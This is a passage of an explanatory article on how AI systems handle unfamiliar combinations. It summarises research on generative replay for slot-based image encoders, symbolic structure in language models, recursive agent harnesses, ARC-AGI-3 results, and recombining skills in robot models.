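The second method, generative replay, happens before any new image arrives. The program encodes familiar images, shuffles their slots to make new combinations, and uses the decoder to draw them. A penguin slot from a snowy picture might go with a desert slot from a picture of a camel. The encoder then learns to recover the slots that went into each drawing. Brady and colleagues ran 15,000 rounds of this with 64 drawings each, training the encoder on 960,000 generated images in total.

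After replay, the encoder can parse a new image in a single pass without using the decoder, so a system of this kind needs to generate scenes only during training. Replay also shows that an encoder can represent the right answers once it has suitable examples to learn from. Replay is similar to training on broad data, except that the system generates the missing combinations itself.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

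Brady and colleagues tested these methods on PUG, a collection of realistic images rendered with a video-game engine. Each image shows one or two animals, drawn from 32 kinds, against one of 10 backgrounds. They held out three types of combination: animals with backgrounds, animals with textures (such as a blue elephant), and pairs of animals.

Their encoders processed patches of the image with a transformer and then gathered the results into three slots. The researchers trained some encoders with labels naming the animals and backgrounds, and trained others without labels, together with a decoder, to reproduce the images. To score the unsupervised encoders, they trained a simple classifier on familiar images to name the contents of the slots, then applied it to the new images.

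Encoders trained from scratch were almost 100% accurate on familiar combinations. Their results on new ones varied enormously:

| Held-out combination | Training images | Test images | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 11,520 | 32,000 | 0.002% and 0.008% with labels, 7.9% without |
| Animal and texture | 27,520 | 16,000 | 53% to 65% |
| Two animals | 21,760 | 21,760 | 96% to 99.9% |

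The two tiny figures are percentages, so out of 32,000 test images they amount to less than one image (0.002%) and two or three images (0.008%), averaged over several training runs. An encoder that always output a familiar pairing would score zero, because the test contains none of those pairings. The encoders may therefore often have recognised one part of the picture and based their output for the other part on it.

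The encoders probably did well on new pairs of animals because the animals in these pictures never overlap. Each pixel then depends on at most one animal, so an encoder can process the two separately. An animal always hides some of its background, so those two are harder to separate. The test with backgrounds also had the fewest training images, so the differences between rows may not be due entirely to how the parts interact.

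With replay, accuracy on new pairings of animals and backgrounds reached 83.4%, compared with 7.9% for the unsupervised encoder trained from scratch without it. Adding search improved the results further.

Replay could not help with new textures, because each slot held an animal together with its texture. Shuffling the slots could put a grey elephant in a new place but could not turn it blue. The choice of parts, which the researchers made here, therefore determines which new combinations a program can train on. Search could still adjust the numbers within a slot, and it clearly improved accuracy on new textures for every encoder.

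### What the improvement depends on

If the theory explains these results, removing the constraint on the decoder should make them much worse. Brady and colleagues removed it by letting the decoder mix information more freely and dropping the penalty on interactions between slots. With replay, the flexible decoder still reached 78.5%, about five percentage points below the constrained one, so most of the improvement in this test did not depend on imposing the constraint explicitly. The researchers suggest that ordinary training may give decoders some of the right bias anyway, which did not happen with the encoders.

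They also tried a convolutional decoder whose description was a single list of numbers, not divided into slots. Before search, it did about as well as the slot-based model on new combinations, but search helped the slot-based model far more. This suggests that separate slots for objects matter a good deal, although the decoders also differed in architecture, which may explain part of the difference.

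Pretraining can also improve performance. On new pairings of animals and backgrounds, unsupervised encoders pretrained on ImageNet still did poorly. Encoders that started from networks such as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, which were trained on much larger collections, did much better, without search or replay. This supports the case for broad data, since these encoders did not have to generate anything and one round of pretraining can serve many later tasks.

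The pretraining results don't show how the large image collections helped. The pretrained networks differed in design and training method as well as in the amount of data, so Brady and colleagues could not isolate the effect of scale. Some of the held-out pairings may also have occurred in the pretraining images, which would mean they were absent only from the final stage of training. The researchers propose training one kind of encoder on steadily larger collections to measure how scale affects the results.

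A generative method replaces some of that data with computation. For a batch of 32 images, a training step took about 55 milliseconds for a small encoder and 366 with a decoder added. Replay added about 170 milliseconds per step, or about 43 minutes over all 15,000 steps. Search takes much more computation because it starts again for every new batch. With 750 steps per batch at 215 milliseconds each, it takes about five seconds per image, or 45 hours for the 32,000 test images. That is too slow for a car to interpret each camera frame, but the car could use an encoder trained with replay.

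### Whether generators combine parts themselves

Replay and search help only if the decoder draws new combinations correctly. The ordinary network in Wiedemer and colleagues' sprite experiments failed to do this.

*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero and colleagues, 2022) had already examined whether models that learn an encoder and a decoder together fail on new combinations because of the encoder's description or the decoder's drawing. Whenever the models failed, the encoder had also described the new combination wrongly. The models succeeded when the test excluded too few combinations to be demanding, or when the factors controlled separate parts of the picture, much as in the pictures of two animals that never overlap. A model that can reproduce its training images may therefore have learned very little about how their parts combine.

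Giving a generator separate factors does not solve the problem either. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025), networks had to generate images from factors that were already separated. They still failed on new combinations because they blended memorised training images instead of combining the factors.

The paper's remedy was to make the networks represent each factor as pixels, either by changing their design or by choosing the training data carefully. To draw a spot at a given place, for example, a network could draw a vertical stripe for its horizontal position and a horizontal stripe for its height, then keep only the area where they cross. Networks that had to work in pixels could combine factors well with relatively little training data. This supports Brady and colleagues' emphasis on how a decoder combines its slots, since a correct list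 of parts was not enough.

A generator may also learn to combine parts late in training. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa and colleagues (2023) studied diffusion models on simple synthetic pictures. A picture is correct only if every part is correct, so its chance of success is roughly the product of the parts' chances. With three parts, the whole picture is right about 13% of the time if each part is right half the time, and about 73% of the time if each is right 90% of the time. Steady progress on the parts can therefore look like a sudden ability to combine them. New combinations of rarer concepts took considerably more training. This would be a problem for replay, because the program would practise on faulty drawings of the things it had seen least.

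How well a generator combines parts in new ways also depends on how it is trained. Farid and colleagues, in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (October 2025), compared models that predict symbols from a fixed list with models that predict continuous values. Continuous training helped models produce new combinations, as did giving them fuller descriptions of each part during training. MaskGIT, a generator that predicts symbols, got better at combining parts when the researchers added a continuous objective based on LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, which he promotes as an alternative to generating pixels.

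Brady and colleagues note that researchers have also begun to use existing image generators for recognition. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures with the help of a description. To choose between "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube", a program can add noise to a photograph and see which description helps the model remove it better. This tests each description against the image, much as a decoder does. Like any other parser, the program still needs a way to propose a few good candidate descriptions, and the generator must have learned to tell the two arrangements apart.

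### From rendered animals to photographs

Brady and colleagues used rendered images because a fair test requires knowing everything that varies in each picture, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs. Their results therefore don't establish whether a decoder could learn the parts of a crowded kitchen, where there may be dozens of objects instead of one or two animals.

The theory also covers only some of the ways images arise. Complex shadows and reflections may not fit the form it assumes, a sum plus a limited polynomial. Enforcing that form exactly takes too much computation at scale, so the decoders in the experiments only approximated it. The good result with the flexible decoder suggests that an exact match isn't always necessary, but the proof doesn't guarantee success without one.

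The mathematics also requires every scene to produce a different image, so that each image has only one correct parse. Heavy occlusion violates this requirement, as when the letter behind a bar could be an E or an F. Gradient search would stop at whichever letter it reached first, because there would be no error left to correct, so the program would still need a prior to choose between them.

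## What current language models, agents and robots do with unfamiliar combinations

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers built the training data themselves and knew exactly which combinations were new. They can't be as sure which combinations are new to a language model trained on much of the web. Some researchers therefore look inside the networks for separate parts and roles. Others give agents tasks far longer than any they practised, or train robots on a short list of demonstrations so that the researchers still know which combinations are missing.

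### Symbolic structure inside trained networks

Smolensky showed in 1990 that a network could represent a structure by multiplying vectors for words by vectors for their roles, but he chose those vectors himself. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, looked for the same structure in networks that nobody had designed to have it.

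Their method, called DISCOVER, is easiest to follow with a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The network's encoder turns the list into a single vector, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector. DISCOVER has three steps:

1. The researchers guess which fillers and roles the vector contains. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be positions counted from the left, from the right or from both ends.
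2. They fit a formula that imitates the network's vectors: W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b. Each f is a vector for a letter, each r is a vector for a position, and ⊗ is the tensor product. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum.
3. They give the decoder the formula's vector instead of the encoder's, and check whether it still writes the right answer.

With positions counted from both ends, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten networks. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left did not, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. A formula that ignored order did very badly, which shows that the method can fail and that a good result is therefore informative. A scheme that identified each position by its neighbouring letters fitted less well than counting from both ends, even though it had more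 adjustable numbers, with 729 roles instead of 21.

McCoy and colleagues then applied DISCOVER to seven large language models, studying OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS in most detail. GPT-OSS did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs and rewrote sentences in three ways, for example by turning statements into questions. At every layer, the researchers replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the input with vectors from their formula. On average, accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unaltered model's. The best formula used roles suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and included information about the preceding words in each word's vector.

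A formula might imitate the vectors well even if the model did not use their separate parts, so the researchers also edited single parts. When the model was given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if it had been given "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives worked 98.0% of the time. Moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8% of the time, even though a verb in the clause then had to change from singular to plural. Across 31 kinds of edit in all six tasks, the average success rate was 90.3%.

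These edits are strong evidence that GPT-OSS uses something like roles and fillers. They also count against the old suspicion that a network would need one unit for "John as lover" and an unrelated one for "John as loved". McCoy and colleagues tested that possibility directly by fitting the formula without certain pairs, such as C in third place, then testing it on lists that contained them. If each pair had its own unrelated code, the formula could place the leftover letters only by chance, and with three such letters it would be right one time in six. It did much better than chance for nearly every network, though the exceptions included GPT-OSS's arithmetic.

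However, the researchers withheld those pairs only from the formula, and the network's training had included them. The experiment shows that the networks represent familiar pairs systematically, but it does not show what they would do with a pair that was absent from their training.

### Compositional representations and poor behaviour

McCoy and colleagues point out that their result makes older failures harder to explain. In COGS, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network with one vector for "hedgehog" and another for the object role should have been able to multiply the two.

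McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise only the combinations it includes. They give the example of word2vec, a 2013 program that stores one vector for each word in a lookup table. Its vectors roughly satisfy the equation king − man + woman = queen, but if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place. The vectors for the other words could still follow a regular pattern, so anyone who examined only those would conclude that the system was compositional. They present this as a possibility to investigate, since a transformer computes its vectors and does not simply look them up.

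The structure they found is also imprecise. The vector for a sentence's final full stop contains much of the sentence, and McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. For complex sentences in GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder got every word right 71% of the time from the model's own vectors and 96% of the time from the formula's approximations of them. They conclude that the model contains a noisy version of a symbolic structure and that the formula removes the noise. But the formula starts from the correct words and positions, so it could also be restoring details that the model had lost.

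Their position, which they call limitivism, lies between that of Fodor and Pylyshyn and that of their opponents. On this view, networks approach symbol systems but never fully become them, and the remaining differences may be useful, for instance in handling parts of language that don't follow strict rules. The 90.3% average fits this view, but it would also fit a symbolic structure that the researchers had described slightly wrongly.

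Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what models represent with what they answer. They used three tests of how an adjective or prefix changes the meaning of a noun:

- AddOne asks whether one sentence follows from another. A runner who set a new record set a record, but if police arrested an alleged thief, it doesn't follow that they arrested a thief.
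- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a wider category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb uses misleading compounds. A trenchcoat is a coat, and a turncoat isn't.

Dhar and colleagues tested four families of models, each in a basic version, a version tuned to follow instructions and a larger version. Simple measurements of the models' internal vectors distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance throughout, with little change between versions. The scores for the models' answers, however, varied widely. On AddOne, LLaMA-2 scored 77.97 in its basic version and 18.01 after instruction tuning. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder scored 77.58 and the larger one 12.62. The researchers conclude that models reliably encode compositional information but don't consistently use it.

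Some of these results may arise because models give the same answer to every question, or nearly every question. Three different models scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, and five scored 33.33 on PLANE. Both scores are weighted F1, which averages the scores for each possible answer, weighted by how common that answer is. On a test with equal numbers of two answers, a model that always gives the same one scores 66.67 for that answer and zero for the other, which average to 33.33. A model would score 78.49 by always giving the more common answer if that answer were right about 85% of the time, and about 4 by always giving the rarer one. A fall from 78 to 18 could therefore mean mainly that a model's usual answer had changed from "yes" to "no".

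The internal measurements had an advantage too. On AddOne and PLANE, they came from a classifier trained on labelled examples, which could beat chance by picking out the adjectives that behave like "alleged". Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use the information in their internal vectors. The models were also small and much less capable than those of late 2026. The study is a good reason not to judge a model by its internal vectors alone, but weak evidence that a model can encode how an adjective and a noun combine and still fail to combine them.

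### Splitting a long task into familiar pieces

People increasingly use language models as agents, which work through a task in many steps. A program around the model, called a harness, selects the text the model receives at each step, runs the model's commands and returns the results. In a common design, the model receives the entire history of the task at every step. As the history grows, it looks less and less like anything in the model's training data.

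Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied an alternative called the Recursive Language Model, or RLM. Suppose the task is to count the questions about places in a huge file. The RLM keeps the file outside the model. The main model reads only small portions of it and writes a program that cuts the file into batches, sends each batch to a fresh language model call and adds up the answers. If the file becomes eight times longer, the same program makes eight times as many calls, each no harder than before.

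Zhang and colleagues call such a task locally in-distribution. The whole task may be unlike anything in training, but each call to the model contains a familiar kind of problem, meaning one the model can respond to reliably whether or not it was trained on that exact input.

They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts. In one version, the model worked inside the RLM, and in another it read the whole text directly. They trained both versions only on short tasks, then tested them on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. One task was to find particular items in a long text. The training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and two such items, while the test texts had 2 to 4 million tokens and eight items.

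The bare model often scored higher than the RLM in training, but its results on the long tasks rose less than its training scores. The RLM improved more slowly in training, and its results on long tasks improved along with its training scores. A harness that let the model write programs, but not call other models from them, also did well when a program alone could solve the task, such as following links in a graph. It did poorly when the task required judging each piece of text, such as deciding what a question was about.

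The bare model may have had difficulty partly because some of the test texts were too long for it to take in, and the researchers had to use a technique to extend its capacity. A second set of experiments reduces this doubt by using collections of 300 documents in both training and testing. In one, the model was trained to find documents with a similar writing style and then tested on finding similar mathematics problems. In another, it was trained on opinions in tweets and then tested on finding errors in transcripts from language models. The RLM again transferred what it had learned better than the bare model and the other harnesses did.

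Zhang and colleagues checked their explanation by comparing the programs written for training tasks with those written for test tasks, and found them very similar. For one group of tasks with known intermediate answers, the smaller calls were also about as accurate in testing as in training. This evidence supports the explanation, but it partly measures familiarity by success. A call that failed would not count as familiar, so the explanation can't be used to predict which tasks a harness will handle.

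Practice on short tasks helped much less with eight harder tests that didn't share an obvious method with the training tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100 for two models.

| System | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM without extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM trained on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM trained by reinforcement on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
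| RLM shown worked solutions to synthetic tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

Without extra training, the weaker model did worse with the harness than without it, while the stronger model did much better. Training the weaker model on short tasks brought its score back only to about where it was without the harness, and the model learned to rely on its own programs and hand less work to other calls. Training it on synthetic tasks raised its score slightly above that level.

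Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, generated the synthetic tasks in the last two rows. It used examples of each kind of test to work out a method that should solve it, then generated practice tasks that called for the same method but had different content. The tests therefore had new content but required methods that the practice tasks had already covered. Meta-learning for compositionality similarly required its designers to know what sort of combination the network would face.

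Another experiment tested whether a model that can solve tasks individually can also solve them in sequence. The researchers chose 87 tasks that the fully trained model, RLM-27B, solved 97.5% of the time, and combined them into random sequences of four. The model had to solve each task to receive the next one, with two attempts at each. If the tasks didn't affect one another, it should have finished at least 90% of the sequences (0.975⁴). It finished 55.2%, because it tried to do all four tasks within one growing history. Extra training taught it to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, which raised the figure to 77.5%. Without that training, a hint to do the same lowered the figure from 55.2% to 47.2%.

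### Which of the three approaches the harness supports

These results most strongly support the case for symbols. A program with variables and loops applies to a list of any length, which is the property Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted from a system of thought. The model could handle longer tasks with the program, and the same model improved less when it had similar practice but no program. Zhang and colleagues call the combination neurosymbolic.

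Supporters of broad data can reply that a neural network wrote the program. Nobody gave the RLM rules for counting questions about places, and the model inside it could sort individual questions only because it had learned from an enormous range of text. The table also supports their view, since the harness gave the weaker model little help. They might add that the harness is temporary, and that a large enough model will eventually handle the whole history without one. The experiments don't test that prediction, because the trained models were far smaller than the leading ones.

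The case for generative models is weaker here. Wong and colleagues also had a language model write a new program for each situation, but the computer used those programs to infer hidden causes, such as an athlete's strength. The RLM's programs only divide up text and collect answers. They contain no model of how the text was produced, so they could not be used to check whether an unexplained detail was a sign of a wrong interpretation.

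All three groups are limited by the need for a person or system to find a good way to divide the task. A file of separate questions is easy to divide, but a kitchen scene is harder because its parts hide one another, and a single patch of the image might not contain enough information for a call to identify what it shows.

### New environments with little experience

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can discover what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments by acting in them, after very little experience. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all of the environments. When the test appeared in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among leading models, 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%.

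On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that let it use OpenAI's features for managing the history of a task. Both scores came out on the same day, so the difference does not show progress over time. The 62.7% score is the one to compare with the earlier 0.50%.

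Even the lower score shows that systems of this kind can learn an unfamiliar environment from little experience. The higher one fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the same model can do much better when a harness manages what it has to read. It is harder to say which ability improved, because an environment can be new as a whole and still consist of familiar elements, and the scores don't show how much practice the models had with similar puzzles. If a developer trains a model on thousands of invented environments, its success on a new one may resemble that of Lake and Baroni's network on a new language. That is a real ability, but it could fail on environments of a different kind.

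### Robots that know the parts but not the pairing

Robots allow a cleaner test, because demonstrations are expensive and researchers can list the ones they used. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that controls a robot's movements using camera images and a written instruction. *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models* (Peng, Lu and Peng, 2026) tested several of these models in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

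In a simplified version of their example, the demonstrations show the robot putting a cube on a rectangular tray and a mug on a round plate, and the test asks it to put the mug on the tray. The model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on about 98% of familiar tasks in two of the task collections, but on only 0.0% and 1.0% of the recombined tasks based on them. On the same recombined tasks, π₀ succeeded 2.0% and 16.0% of the time, and a newer version, π₀.₅, 35.5% and 46.6%. All three models had learned from large collections of robot data.

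They had nevertheless learned something that a suitable intervention could recombine. An earlier study by Li had averaged a robot model's internal vectors for the words of an instruction over many runs of one task, producing a vector T₁, and had done the same for a second task to get T₂. At each moment, the method changes the model's internal state h as follows:

h → h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

Here α rises steadily from 0 to 1. At the start, the change strengthens the first task and suppresses the second, so the robot picks up the mug. The change is zero halfway through, and by the end it strengthens the second task, so the robot heads for the tray. This raised π₀'s success rate from 2.0% to 81.0% on one collection and from 16.0% to 85.0% on the other, without altering its weights.

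This result bears on McCoy and colleagues' puzzle because the network already contained the movements in a form that could be joined together. It seems to fail at turning a new instruction into the right sequence of movements. But the experimenter still does part of the composing, since the method works only if someone has already decided which two tasks to join and in what order.

Peng and colleagues used the same technique to make training data. They let the steered robot attempt each new pairing in the simulator, kept the attempts that succeeded within a time limit, and labelled each one with an instruction that combined parts of the two original instructions. This produced about 30 to 40 demonstrations for each task. After training on these demonstrations, π₀ succeeded on 85.9% and 90.5% of the recombined tasks without steering. Its success on the familiar tasks fell slightly, from 96.8%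 to 95.6% and from 98.8% to 96.1%.

The researchers showed that a robot can produce its own examples of missing combinations, as generative replay did for animals and backgrounds. But the improvement from 2.0% to 85.9% doesn't show that the robot learned to combine skills in general. The researchers made demonstrations for the pairings they tested, so these were no longer new at test time. To show a general improvement, they would have had to leave some pairings out of the synthetic data as well. The evidence covers only sequences of two skills in simulation.

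### Generating data for missing tasks

Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, started from fewer tasks. Each task in their simulator combines a robot arm, an object, an obstacle and an objective, such as pushing a plate past a wall. One arm and four options for each of the other factors give 64 tasks, and the researchers used real simulator data for 14 of them. If the factors had simple, separate effects, like the prices in the café, ten well-chosen tasks would be enough to infer the rest.

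A diffusion model learned to generate steps of experience, each consisting of a situation, an action and what happened next. It had a separate encoder and decoder for each object, obstacle and objective, and it learned from the data how these affect one another. The model then generated about a million steps for each of the other 50 tasks. The researchers trained a robot controller on each set and gave it ten trial runs. If the controller succeeded often enough, they added its generated data to the training set for the next round.

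After four rounds, the controllers succeeded about 55% of the time on 32 of the missing tasks, up 22 percentage points from the first attempt. Nearly every task had been solved at least once. The 55% figure is based on the best controller found for each task in any round, so it somewhat overstates the method's performance, although the average within each round also rose.

Dividing the data into meaningful parts helped, and a transformer that cut the same data into equal pieces, regardless of meaning, did worst in the first round. But the connections between the parts worked better when they were learned. In a direct test without generated data, a controller that learned the connections succeeded about twice as often as one whose connections experts had fixed in advance. In the diffusion model, every other part relied heavily on information about the robot arm, which the experts' design had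 left until last. This suggests a compromise between the symbolic and data-driven approaches, in which people name the parts and the network learns how they interact.

Broad data reduced the need for that help. In the full set of 256 tasks with four arms, an ordinary generator with no separate parts produced useful data when trained on at least 182 tasks. Controllers trained on its data came within 15% of the results from real data. The difference was much larger when the generator was trained on only 56 tasks.

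Even poor generated data could be a useful starting point. For two difficult tasks, controllers trained on the generated data succeeded only 8% and 12% of the time. When a robot began with that data and then practised in the simulator, its success rate reached 80% to 100% within 500,000 steps. A robot that started without the data had still not succeeded after 5 million steps.

The simulator gave this system the positions of the arm, object and obstacle as numbers, and the system also received the identity of the object and obstacle in each task. A robot with only a camera would first have to find them in the image. The method also needs trial runs on the missing tasks, about 20,000 steps for each, to separate good generated data from bad. These runs are much easier to do in a simulator than with a real arm.

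### Rare situations on the road

Trial runs are hardest to arrange where mistakes are most dangerous. In the earlier example, one road scene in 100,000 contained a baby, so a million recorded scenes would include only about ten. Nobody can safely stage more. A simulator could place a baby in thousands of recorded streets, in different light and weather and behind different parked cars, so the combination would no longer be rare in the training data.

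Both robot studies relied on the simulator to reject bad examples. For a car, a simulator can check whether the vehicle stopped in time for the simulated baby, but not whether real babies look and move like the simulated one. If they don't, the car could learn the wrong behaviour and still pass its test, because the test has the same fault as the training. The ten real recordings may therefore be more useful for checking the simulator than as extra training examples.

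A simulator also needs a list of things to combine. If the list includes babies, fog and parked vans, a program can generate many arrangements of them that no engineer would have thought of. But the car will not practise avoiding a mattress that falls off a lorry unless someone has put mattresses on the list, however many scenes the simulator produces.
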